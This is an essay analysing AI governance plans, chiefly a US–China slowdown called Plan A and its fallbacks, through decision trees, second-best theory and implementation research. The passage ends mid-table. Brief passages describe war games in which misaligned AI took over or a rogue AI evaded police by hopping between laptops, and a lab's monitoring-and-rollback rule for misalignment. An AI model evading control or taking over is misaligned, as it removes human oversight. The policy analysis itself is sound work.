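The scores are harder to estimate than the probabilities, because each has to cover everything that happens after the stop. A switch to another plan needs its own calculation. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that three or four of them ended in a similar half-finished state. Countries had agreed to shut down most data centres and rebuild slowly, but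 the United States or China had a small secret project, and a rogue AI was moving from laptop to laptop to avoid the police. Time ran out in each of these games, so nobody learned what that state was worth.

One stopping point can also cover very different outcomes. If the last step of the example fails, developers may have stayed at the old limit with most of the science done, or they may have lost control of their systems. Scoring these outcomes separately and averaging them is better than picking one number for "failed at step 5".

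### Why half a plan can be worse than none

An economy must meet certain conditions to reach the best possible outcome. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in *The General Theory of Second Best* that if one of these conditions cannot be met, the best outcome still available will generally require breaking some of the others. Meeting more of the conditions is therefore not always an improvement.

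Suppose a single company makes all the paint in a town. To sell q tins a day it has to charge 100 − q dollars each. A tin costs $20 to make, and making it does $50 of damage to the river. The town's net benefit in dollars a day is then

30q − q²/2

which is highest at 30 tins. The town can reach that point with two reforms: letting in competitors, and charging paint makers $50 a tin for the pollution.

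| | No pollution charge | $50 charge |
|---|---|---|
| One company | 40 tins, benefit $400 | 15 tins, benefit $338 |
| Competition | 80 tins, loss $800 | 30 tins, benefit $450 |

Both reforms together make the town better off, but either one alone makes it worse off. The monopoly overcharged buyers, but its low output also protected the river. Competition removes that protection, and the charge alone cuts output that was already only slightly above the ideal amount.

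People who cite the theorem tend to forget its limits. It removes the guarantee that meeting more of the conditions will improve things, but it doesn't guarantee harm. If each tin did only $5 of damage, for example, competition alone would raise the town's benefit from $2,200 to $2,800. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston showed in 1965 that the usual conditions can still be worth meeting in parts of an economy that the broken condition doesn't affect. The theorem is also about economies, where quantities adjust smoothly, while most steps of an AI plan either happen or don't. It is therefore a reason to look for problems in a half-finished plan, but a critic still has to identify them.

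### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson has pointed out that a shortage of computing power may protect the world, because it limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go. Plan A lets companies build far more chips and relies on the deal to keep them from misusing the extra power. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Forethought, July 2026), Davidson compared this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds structures out of dry tinder to study the fire.

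In the scenario, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year between 2030 and 2033. Three years of that is a factor of about 125, which Davidson rounds to 100. Growth then slows, but it still adds roughly another hundredfold by 2040, for a total of 10,000. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion s times as fast, then growth by a factor of C makes it faster by

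s^(log₁₀ C)

Davidson uses s = 5 and attributes it to the AI Futures Project. A collapse in 2033 would then lead to an explosion 25 (5²) times as fast as one in 2030. For 2040, the figure is about 600 (5⁴).

Members of the project have given other values for s. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that s was something like 3, and Larsen puts it at 6, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The table applies these figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

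| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Length after a collapse in 2033 | Length after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |

The 2040 column extrapolates a rough estimate over four orders of magnitude, and it is probably too extreme. More chips can't speed up some parts of research, such as waiting for a physical experiment to finish. If such waiting made up a tenth of the original year, the explosion would last about 50 days after a collapse in 2033 and 37 days after one in 2040. Both would still be dangerously fast, but the years after 2033 would add little to the danger.

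Besides using its stored-up chips, a country that broke the deal could adopt, all at once, every published method that governments had forbidden as too dangerous. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an explosion would also rise every year. Davidson expects this to make the pause less stable, since anyone who fears that a rival is about to start has a reason to start first. The stored-up chips therefore make a collapse worse and more likely, so an estimator who adjusts only the score, and not the probability of collapse, will understate the problem.

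How much harm a collapse does depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times as fast can't do much more harm. But if computing power would have been too scarce for an explosion without Plan A, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the plan would have created a new danger.

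*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by a co-author of the plan, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, and at 20 percent if there is no slowdown. The plan's team estimates that about half of such deals would fail within that time. Even if every failure ended in disaster, the chance of a great future would be about 48 percent, half of 95 and more than twice the 20 percent without a slowdown. On these numbers, a well-run deal would be better than no slowdown however much danger had built up by the time it failed. But a reader who puts the chance at 90 percent with no slowdown would need 85 percent of the failed deals to end well for the plan to break even.

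### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A prepares for a breakdown of its deal between the United States and China with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would work only while the rival government kept sending them encrypted permission. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own sites as it left, or the other country would destroy them. Both would keep a smaller reserve in "cold storage", in proportion to what they had before the deal, and the world would return to something like 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this is a fail-safe, and that governments could attempt Plan A without it at greater risk.

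According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, the data centres are in odd locations close to the rival because putting them further away would raise the chance of a war over them, of the owner successfully defending them, or of both countries deciding that destroying them was too much trouble.

Davidson doubts that destruction would come in time. If an explosion takes two weeks, a government that spends three days checking the evidence has used up about a fifth of that time. A country that had planned to cheat could also copy its AI models elsewhere before the strike, fly in troops to defend the buildings and disable the system that shuts down the chips. One reader of Forethought replied that good enough verification would solve most of these problems. That is plausible for detection, but it doesn't address Davidson's main worry.

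A government might not choose to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each country knows that if it attacks, the other will hit back. By the same logic, China would leave American data centres alone, since it would lose its own if it attacked them, and the cheating would go unpunished. Attacking would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent, but the United States holds 80 percent of the reserves and China holds 8 percent. Carrying out the threat would take China from about half of America's computing power to a tenth.

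Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, either. Chip factories could soon replace the lost chips, and robots could soon replace the factories, so the factories and robots would have to be destroyed too. By 2040 that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to destruction on this scale.

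Suppose a collapse scores +20 if the data centres are destroyed, because researchers have learned something about alignment in the meantime, and −60 if they survive. With these invented scores, and 0 for never having tried, the data centres have to be destroyed at least 75 percent of the time for a collapse to be no worse on average than never having tried. Davidson thinks the two countries would be unlikely to follow through on destroying factories and robots, and suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would address the risk of hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the economy before anyone could object.

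### Limiting chips, and learning in the meantime

Davidson would rather stop the growth in chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If that deal broke down, the racers would first have to build more data centres, and Kokotajlo agrees in the 80,000 Hours interview that this inherently takes a long time.

However, better methods may be a more dangerous way to improve AI than more chips. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable text, but those with few may turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Methods also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. A reader of Forethought objected that progress through software is much less predictable, because somebody might invent a new kind of AI that learns from far less data.

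Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start by limiting chips, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more data centres later, but would hate to knock down ones they already had. Larsen would like someone to write a version of Plan A along these lines, and thinks it would be easier to enforce than the original. So the dry tinder objection is a strong one against one design for a slowdown, but much weaker against slowing down in general.

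A reviewer who broadly endorses Plan A questioned whether speed is the main source of risk. The reviewer argued that a later explosion would be safer because researchers would know more about alignment in 2035 than in 2030, and that people and AI systems would both have some influence over its speed. This is a good reply if the pause produces methods that developers can apply quickly. If the methods need months of testing at every stage, a two-week explosion leaves no time to use them, and the extra knowledge helps much less.

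### Does a poorer version of Plan A still help?

Ryan Greenblatt seems to contradict Davidson when he claims that Plan A tolerates partial or poorer implementation. In the fuller remarks that thezvi quotes, Greenblatt says that nearby proposals still seem good, that badly done versions can grow into better ones, and that verification and very strong transparency are enough to "go pretty far".

Greenblatt and Davidson are mostly talking about different failures. Greenblatt's remarks better fit a deal that is crude from the start but lasts ten years, while Davidson's objection is about an excellent deal that collapses in its fourth year. A plan could easily work despite being done badly and still be dangerous to abandon partway.

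There is at least one estimate for the first kind. The co-author who gave the figures of 95 and 20 percent also considered a ten-year slowdown that caps computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and gave it a 50 percent chance of leading to a great future. That is 40 percent of the way from no slowdown, at 20 percent, to the full plan, at 95 percent. This supports Greenblatt, though it is one person's guess and assumes the deal lasts the full ten years.

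The same co-author warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can be worse than none. It may use up the public's willingness to pause or a leading country's head start, and there may be more chips when it ends. The number of years gained is also a poor measure of a slowdown's value. If there had been a long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the co-author suggests that researchers would have spent it studying systems that were about to become obsolete. Five years of work on the right kind of AI, with help from AI systems, could reduce the danger more than ten years of work on much less capable systems would.

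About ten of the war games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than the others. But roughly two went wrong in a way that bears directly on Greenblatt's claim. The players tried a brute-force version that restricted computing power without making research transparent. Because they couldn't see what the chips were being used for, they kept reducing the amount of computing power allowed. Few people could work with the AI systems, the systems couldn't do alignment research, and after a couple of years the world was not much safer. Then a new American administration lifted the restrictions, development raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over.

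Two games can't establish how likely this is, particularly when the people running them helped write the plan. They do suggest that the plan's robustness depends on which part is missing. Greenblatt counts very strong transparency as part of the core, and these games left it out. Kokotajlo's own colleagues disagreed about this, and some thought full transparency was nice to have but ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

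The disagreement matters because transparency is a likely concession. Full transparency would expose AI companies' trade secrets, and governments would worry that it would help secret projects. One compromise is to isolate selected auditors from the outside world, let them see everything, and publish only what they agree is relevant to safety. The co-author estimates that full transparency would give the public 90 percent of the information that matters for safety decisions and let secret projects use 38 percent of all progress. With the compromise, these figures fall to 40 and 24 percent, so the public would lose more than half of the useful information, while secret projects would lose a little over a third of what they could have used.

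### Which stages are useful on their own?

Plan A's supporters also recommend smaller policies that need no treaty. Rodriguez and Cox list several from their interview with Kokotajlo: limits on how companies divide their computing power, chip tracking, whistleblower protection, more AI expertise in government, and either enforcing export controls or repealing them. They also suggest that engineers start building verification devices and equipment that restricts a data centre to serving customers.

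The limit on computing power would require companies to use 80 percent of it for customers and only 20 percent for research and development. In the Plan A scenario, research takes about half at the start of 2029, so the rule would cut research computing by a factor of 2.5. If every tenfold increase in computing speeds up progress by a factor of 3 to 6, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take between 19 and 24 months. The extra 7 to 12 months would be a real gain from a rule that the American government could impose alone on the leading companies, though a later government could undo it almost immediately.

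Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the small reforms in the scenario's early years are good but that none seriously changes the picture. Stronger domestic rules would do more, and he wants them before a deal with China partly because their benefits start immediately. If a company made a breakthrough while diplomats were still negotiating, the rules would already apply.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* overlaps with this list. It includes faster work on verification, better defences against disruption from AI, and diplomacy that keeps international cooperation possible. The report behind it, from the think tank IFP, calls for a fully verifiable data centre and government research programmes on verification. If there is never a treaty, this work will have cost some money but will still have produced better ways to audit data centres.

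The same list recommends extending America's lead over China, partly through tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. A longer lead gives the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations. But Plan A offers China a chance to catch up, and a government that had spent years widening the gap might find that offer harder to make. So whether anyone would regret the policy depends on which larger plan it serves. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh similarly warns that some proposals look great at first but fail once somebody traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

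Sorting the main measures by what they would be worth alone gives a rough order, from the safest to the riskiest.

| Measure | If the rest of the plan never happens | As part of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection and government expertise | Useful against many kinds of misconduct | Helps to expose cheating and enforce the rules |
| Verification research | Modestly useful for security and auditing | Essential |
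| The 80/20 limit on computing power | Gains some months | A first step towards stricter limits |
| Publishing AI research | Mixed, since it helps safety researchers and secret projects alike | Lets everyone see what is being trained |
| An agreement without verification | May hold back only the honest side | Gives verification a legal basis |
| Data centres that a rival can destroy | A new weakness with little benefit | Makes a collapse less dangerous |
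| Many more chips under a capability ceiling | Fuel for a faster race | Lets developers afford safer but less efficient AI |

These are judgements, and the row on publishing is the most debatable. 1a3orn, who criticised the AI Futures Project's deal for having no way to settle disputes, would still welcome open and reproducible AI science, because people can't otherwise understand what is happening in AI. Someone with that view would put publishing near the top, while someone who mainly fears secret projects would put it near the bottom.

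Some plans are designed to build up in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the text of a full treaty and a series of smaller steps leading to it. A staged design helps only if each stage is a tolerable place to stop, and the last two rows of the table show stages that shouldn't be separated. If companies build the chips first and governments settle later how to destroy them, a collapse in between would leave the world with all the chips and no means of removing them.

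## How much does a fallback add?

Scoring a plan by where it stops leaves out what people do next. Governments that fail to get a treaty will do something else, and how well that works depends partly on what the attempt used up. A decision tree includes those later choices by branching wherever chance affects the outcome or somebody has to choose. John Magee explained the method to managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1964, and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968) taught how to solve such trees by "averaging out and folding back".

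This method is now usually called backward induction. The analyst starts with the last choice anyone will face, works out the expected value of each option, and keeps the best one. The analyst then treats that choice as an outcome with a known value and moves back to the choice before it. The work has to start at the end because the value of an early choice depends on what people will do later.

Suppose the five-step example is an all-or-nothing plan, and the governments have a fallback worth 20. They can switch to it at any time until they start to rely on verification, so their last chance to switch comes just after they sign the agreement.

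| Decision point | Value of going on | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| After the agreement | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 33.6 | 20 |
| After political will has formed | 0.6 × 33.6 + 0.4 × 20 = 28.2 | 20 |
| At the start | 0.5 × 28.2 + 0.5 × 20 = 24.1 | 20 |

Continuing is better at every point, so the governments should attempt the plan and switch only if step 1 or 2 fails, which happens 70 percent of the time. Complete success contributes 10.1 of the 24.1, and the fallback contributes the other 14.

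If attempting the plan destroyed the fallback, the plan would be worth only 10.1, and the governments would do better to take the 20 immediately.

The fallback adds far more than improving a late step could. Making the last step certain to succeed would add 2.5, because only 13 worlds in 100 reach it. Even making political will certain would add only 10.1.

The fallback adds 14 points to the attempt, but the attempt adds only 4.1 to the fallback, since the governments could have had 20 from the fallback alone. An advocate who quotes 24.1 as the value of the plan is crediting it with the 20 points they could have had without it.

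Let P be the chance of complete success, V its value, F the value of the fallback, and s the chance that the plan fails with the fallback still available. Attempting the plan is better than taking the fallback at once if

P × V + s × F > F, or F < P × V / (1 − s)

In the example the limit is 10.1 / 0.3, or about 34. A government with a fallback worth more than that should use it immediately. With a fallback worth 20, the attempt is worthwhile only if the fallback survives at least 71 percent of the failures at steps 1 and 2.

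### The option to abandon a project

Economists have studied the same problem in business. Alexander Robichek and James Van Horne argued in *Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1967) that companies undervalue a project if they assume they must run it to the end, because they could stop early and sell the equipment. In 1977 Stewart Myers called such opportunities "real options", by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something. The standard text, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), stresses that an irreversible investment uses up an option, and that losing the option is a real cost even though nobody is billed for it.

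Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman applied the idea to research in 1981. They showed that a project can be worth starting even if committing to all of it in advance would be a bad investment. Suppose the first stage costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of a promising result. The second stage costs 10 and pays 30, but only if the first result was promising. Committing to both stages loses 5 on average. Paying for the first and continuing only after a promising result gains 3 on average. The freedom to stop is worth 8, because it saves the second payment of 10 in 80 percent of cases.

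The theory's advice to pay attention to what each step makes impossible still applies to an AI plan, even though such a plan isn't much like a factory. Nobody can sell a half-finished treaty, and a safer world has no market price. The theory also assumes that one owner decides when to stop, whereas a slowdown involves at least two governments, each with its own view of when the plan has failed.

### When to switch

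Robichek and Van Horne's original rule was to abandon a project as soon as abandoning it was worth more than running it to the end. Edward Dyl and Hugh Long pointed out in 1969 that this can be too soon, because the company might do better by stopping later. The fallback should therefore be compared with the best way of continuing, which includes the chance to switch later.

By this rule, governments may need to switch to the fallback before anything has failed. In the version with harmful stages, where a collapse leaves the world worse off, the plan is worth only 11.4 on the day the governments sign. If they still have a fallback worth 20, they should switch to it that day. If they could have foreseen this, they had no reason to start the plan.

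The rule also gives a trigger, a condition set in advance for switching to the fallback. In the all-or-nothing version, once the governments have signed, the last two steps have a 48 percent chance of both succeeding. Continuing is better than a fallback worth 20 only if the chance of working verification is above 20 / 48, or about 42 percent. That estimate was 70 percent when the plan began, so it can fall a long way before switching becomes the better choice.

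A probability is a poor trigger by itself, because people can adjust it to avoid an unwelcome decision. A better trigger is an event that would bring the estimate below 42 percent, such as inspectors still having no access to the largest data centres 18 months after the signing. Somebody must also have the authority to act when that event occurs.

Choosing early helps because people become attached to their own decisions. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students divide research money between two parts of a company. When the chosen part did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice from someone else.

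AI developers have at least one published rule of this kind. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes checking a model for signs of misalignment during training, returning to an earlier version if any appear, and trying again with what the researchers have learned. If the researchers are "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", they should change plans and explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable. It is sensible to focus on consistent failures, because they suggest a deeper problem, while a new failure each time may mean progress. Specifying how many repeated failures should trigger the change would make the rule harder to argue away under commercial pressure.

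### Fallbacks that expire or share a weakness

Fallbacks lose value while people work on something else. If the one in the example loses a tenth of its value each year, it falls below 71 percent after a little over three years. A negotiation that takes four years to fail would therefore leave the governments worse off, on average, than if they had never tried the plan. Setting a deadline for the talks could help more than slightly raising their chance of success.

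The other common weakness is that the fallback shares a precondition with the main strategy. Suppose the fallback also needs political will. It can't help in the half of cases where step 1 fails, so it adds 4 points instead of 14. If it also needs an agreement between the same governments, it will usually add nothing when step 2 fails either.

A planner should therefore estimate the fallback's chance of success assuming the main plan has failed. For example, stricter domestic regulation might have a 50 percent chance of passing Congress, but a much lower chance if the main plan failed because voters stopped worrying about AI. Using the 50 percent figure would be the same mistake as using an unconditional probability for a step in a chain.

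### Plans B, C, D and S

Real fallbacks matter a great deal to Plan A because its authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours. Their scenario includes a flowchart of the main alternatives an American president might choose from in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo explains the flowchart on the Lawfare podcast.

Plan D is to race to superintelligence as fast as possible, which is roughly what would happen by default. Plan C is to slow down a little for safety while staying ahead of China. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the American lead at about six months, so Plan C would gain a few months at most. Plan B adds aggressive measures to slow China down, such as strict export controls, cyber sabotage and, at the extreme, military strikes on its AI projects. None of these plans needs a deal with China, but Plan S, the complete shutdown, does. Kokotajlo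 also mentions an option outside the flowchart, in which the United States acts cautiously on its own and hopes China does the same.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already ordered similar plans by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years of safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a limited amount of computing power to reduce the risk. The labels don't quite match those in *AI 2040*, where Plan D is the race, but the order is useful because it shows what may still be possible when there isn't enough political will for a better plan.

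The table matches the *AI 2040* versions to the five-step example. It shows judgements, not the authors' own assessments.

| Plan | Failure after which it is most useful | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| B: hinder rivals | Step 1, if only China is unwilling, or step 2 | China catching up, or hiding and defending its projects |
| C: spend the lead on safety | Step 1 or 2 | Losing the lead |
| D: race | Open after almost any failure, but is no improvement on the baseline | Destruction of the chips |
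| S: shut down | Step 4, and sometimes step 2 or 3 | Collapse of the agreement |

Plan D shows why a fallback needs a score. It will nearly always be available, but if racing is what would have happened anyway, it scores 0 by definition. Racing after Plan A fails therefore adds nothing, and the race may be worse if there are more chips by then.

Plan C has the clearest expiry date. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop Chinese developers from evading export controls and training models on the outputs of American ones. It warns that the chance to do this may not last. With that lead, Plan C would last two to four times as long as it would today. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from weaker Chinese competition, but its estimate could still be right.

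Plan A would deliberately give up the United States' lead by making research transparent, to prevent one government or company from gaining too much power. If the deal collapsed in its fourth year, each country would have the other's methods, and the United States would have no lead left to use. That would also weaken Plan B, which might gain years by slowing a rival that is six months behind but would gain less by slowing one that has caught up.

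Destroying the new data centres would undo the growth in computing power, but nobody can unpublish the research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post raised this objection and argued that people who are so unsure which policy is right should prefer plans they can amend later, unlike full transparency. But safety research would be public too, and some of it would still be useful in a race.

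Plans B and C therefore protect mostly against failure at the first two steps. That protection still matters, because 70 percent of attempts in the example fail there. If the United States wants a slowdown and China doesn't, both plans are possible. If the United States doesn't want one, only the company version of Plan C is left, and it depends on the restraint of whoever is ahead. Kokotajlo was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it.

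### When is a shutdown still possible?

Plan S, a shutdown, needs at least as much political will as Plan A, as well as an agreement and inspections. The detailed proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and centres on verification because the two countries don't trust each other. So Plan S is usually a poor fallback when Plan A fails for lack of will or trust.

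A simpler deal to stop could sometimes work where Plan A fails. Plan A needs agreement on research sharing, capability limits, growth rates and the location of data centres. Two governments that were equally frightened but couldn't settle those terms might still agree to stop. And if monitoring devices didn't work, inspectors could still check that a data centre had no power, which is much easier than checking what its chips are doing.

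One reader of the launch post proposed a version of Plan S that would be slow to reverse. The United States, its allies and China would destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories depend on, and would break up the teams who know how to build them. The reader thought rebuilding all this and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal if it collapsed.

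One of Plan A's authors replied that governments willing to carry out Plan A might well be willing to do this, and that it could be as good or better. But the author worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Such a project wouldn't matter much in Plan A, where everyone else has far more computing power, but it could become the most advanced in the world if everyone else had stopped. The reader put the chance that spies would discover it at over 70 percent and expected other countries to bomb it. That leaves up to a 30 percent chance that spies would miss it, which is a lot for a plan meant to prevent the first dangerous system.

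According to thezvi, Plan A doesn't recommend Plan S, mainly because such an agreement would probably be unstable and hard to get support for. The concern about instability is weaker if rebuilding takes 20 years. It also matters what people would do with the time. Some readers wanted to use it to make humans more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment themselves. The author thought that substantially raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60. Few agreements have held for that long under such pressure.

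Plan S is most promising after a failure at step 4. By then the two governments have a working agreement and inspectors in the data centres, and they lack only a solution to alignment. They could keep the existing limit, lower it, or shut down development.

Nate Soares hopes that evidence from an attempt at Plan A would persuade world leaders to back a shutdown, and that hope depends mostly on this kind of failure. He expects people working with AI systems on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should continue to superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

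Switching could account for most of the plan's expected value, as in this example with invented numbers. If the chance that alignment research succeeds in the five-step example drops from 0.6 to 0.05, the plan succeeds completely less than 1 percent of the time, which contributes 0.8 points. It fails at alignment 20 percent of the time. If leaders heed the evidence in a quarter of those cases, and a shutdown at that point is worth 80 points, switching contributes 4 points, nearly five times as much as complete success.

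The quarter is the weakest assumption here. If the researchers converge on wrong answers, they will think they have succeeded, and governments don't switch to a fallback when everything seems to be going well. Soares acknowledges this, and says humans would more likely push on than listen. Plan S would therefore need a trigger that doesn't depend on the researchers' own confidence. One possibility is to require outside teams, using different AI systems, to reach the same result independently by a fixed date, with a shutdown if they don't.

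### Alternatives inside each step

A fallback can also replace a single step and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Dickens (2026) criticises "depth-first" plans, which rely on one path and fail if any assumption along it is false. Dickens uses Google's April 2025 safety plan as an example, counting eight conditions it needs to succeed and saying there are more. For instance, AI must improve without sudden jumps, Google's tests must reveal dangerous abilities, and an AI good enough to solve alignment must not itself be a threat.

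A breadth-first plan has several actions that depend on different assumptions. One works if condition A holds, another works without A but needs B, and a third works without either but needs C. Dickens wants every component of a plan, and the parts of each component, to be built this way. Google's plan already does this a little, since the company aims to train models that don't pursue harmful goals and also prepares to limit the damage if a model has them anyway.

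Multiplying separate estimates for Dickens's eight conditions would probably exaggerate the chance of failure, because some conditions make others more likely. If AI improves gradually, for example, developers are also more likely to have time to respond to new dangers. But the basic complaint is fair, because a plan is incomplete unless it covers what happens when a test misses something.

Engineers have long known that spare parts usually protect a machine better than a spare machine does. Suppose every step in the five-step example has a second, independent route with the same chance of success as the first. The steps' chances of success rise to 0.75, 0.84, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.96, and the whole plan's chance rises to 46 percent. With two independent copies of the whole plan instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 19 percent, because one failed step ruins a copy even if its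 other steps succeed. When each step has its own spare route, the plan can still continue after one route fails.

The comparison overstates how much spare routes add, because real ones are rarely independent. If political will has no second route, the 46 percent falls to 31. Dickens thinks breadth matters most in the choice between whole strategies. This is right when a strategy's preconditions could all fail together. If nobody wants a treaty, having six ways to verify one doesn't help, but a plan that needs no treaty might.

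Plan A has more fallbacks in some places than its story describes. One of its authors told a reader that if guards and monitoring couldn't safely contain AI systems as capable as top human experts, the pause would have to come at a lower level of capability. That would preserve the containment part of step 4, but the weaker AI systems would also help less with the research. Another participant in the discussion preferred to restrict chips heavily and let research continue, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A negotiator who had worked out both versions could offer the second if the first proved unacceptable.

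Dickens also wants AI companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and wants governments to require a plan for each possible future on a list, including different speeds of AI progress. A law like that could easily produce documents that nobody intends to follow. Regulators could make it more useful by asking which staff and how much computing power a company has set aside for each alternative.

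### The case against having a fallback

Preparing two plans takes more people and money than preparing one. In the example, if work on the fallback halved the chance of complete success, that chance would fall by about 5 points. That loss is worth accepting for a fallback that adds 14 points, but not for the one that shares the need for political will and adds only 4. The fallbacks that need the fewest extra resources use the same preparations as the main plan without depending on the same decision. Chip tracking is one such preparation, since it would help with a treaty, a shutdown or tighter export controls.

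A fallback may also make people try less hard. Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman tested this in *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit* (2016). They gave people a sentence-unscrambling task and promised a reward, such as a free snack, to those who did well enough. Some participants first had to think of other ways to get free food in case they failed. These participants did worse than people without a backup plan, and further experiments suggested that they wanted the reward less.

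Christina Napolitano and Alexandra Freund reported five studies in *First Evidence for "The Backup Plan Paradox"* (2019). In one, participants could prepare a crib sheet for a test. Those who felt they had put more into it were more likely to use it, but it didn't help them more than it helped the others. The evidence from the five studies was mainly correlational, so it can't rule out that people who expected to fail prepared more thoroughly.

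Putting in less effort can be the right choice when there is a fallback. Suppose success is worth 100, and reaching a chance e of success takes 100e² worth of effort. Without a fallback, the best choice is a 50 percent chance of success, which has an expected value of 25 after subtracting the effort. With a fallback worth 20, the best choice is a 40 percent chance, and the expected value rises to 36. This reasoning can't fully explain Shin and Milkman's result, though, because thinking about other free food didn't make any more of it available.

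Results from laboratory students working for a free snack may not apply to governments pursuing a treaty. Governments can have one group work on the main plan and another on the fallback, which an individual can't do. Officials also have more at stake than the students did. But their interests may differ from the public's. A minister whose career would survive Plan C has less reason to fight for Plan A, even if the public would lose a great deal.

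The effect on bargaining is harder to predict. A good alternative normally helps negotiators because they can refuse a bad offer, but a weak one may not help. In *Anchors Weigh More Than Power* (2015), Michael Schaerer, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky found that people with a weak alternative made less ambitious first offers than people with none, apparently because the weak alternative became their starting point.

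Plan B raises a special difficulty because it is directed at the other party. American preparations for sabotage might persuade China to sign, or might convince it that the United States never meant to keep a deal. Suppose they reduce the chance of an agreement from 0.6 to 0.4. If the fallback is still worth 20, the value of the example plan falls only from 24.1 to 22.7. But if China saw Plan B coming, it would probably hide its chips and defend its data centres, which would reduce the fallback's value too.

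A fallback can also tempt a government to leave a deal even if it doesn't help the world. If Washington thinks it would win a race, it will find Plan D attractive, even though Plan D scores 0 for the world. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres is partly meant to make leaving less attractive. Friedman objects that it could do the opposite. Unlike nuclear forces, a data centre built to be easy to destroy can't survive a first strike and hit back, so a government that fears an attack may seize or sabotage the other country's sites first, or act on a false alarm.

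## How can a plan survive the failure of an early step?

In 1966 the US Economic Development Administration announced a $23 million project to create 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, for the long-term unemployed, most of them from racial minorities. The Port of Oakland would use federal money to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline would hire local unemployed people.

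The airline refused any terms that would let the agency take its money back if the hiring fell short. A training programme needed approval from the airline, two federal departments, a Californian department and the agency. After nearly two years of talks, one of the federal departments vetoed it. In 1968 the port announced that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned, and the agency did not refuse the extra money until 1969. Nobody signed a contract for the architects' plans until mid-1971. The agency spent about $10 million and created at most about 100 jobs, few if any of which went to the long-term unemployed.

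Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984) made this project famous among people who study government. The failure is odd because, as O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to reach a great many agreements and then stick to them.

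Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points at which somebody had to make a decision. Many of these decisions involved more than one party, so the project needed 70 agreements in all. They then multiplied the probabilities, treating the agreements as independent. The table repeats their calculation.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Number of agreements that brings the chance below half |
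|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

Many government programmes work, although hardly any should if these figures describe government in general. The United States pays pensions to tens of millions of people every month and has built a national network of motorways, and each of these must have taken far more than 70 agreements. Either officials agree nearly all the time, or the multiplication leaves out what they do when they disagree.

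### Four ways round a refusal

*The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen, 1982) adds the rules for alternatives and conditional chances to the multiplication and reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. The fuller theory also covers four tactics that officials can use: persistence, packaging several approvals together, starting a bandwagon, and reducing the policy. The figures below, which are invented and not Bowen's, show what each tactic could do for a project that needs 70 agreements with an 80 percent chance each.

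| Tactic | Chance that everything goes through |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6 million |
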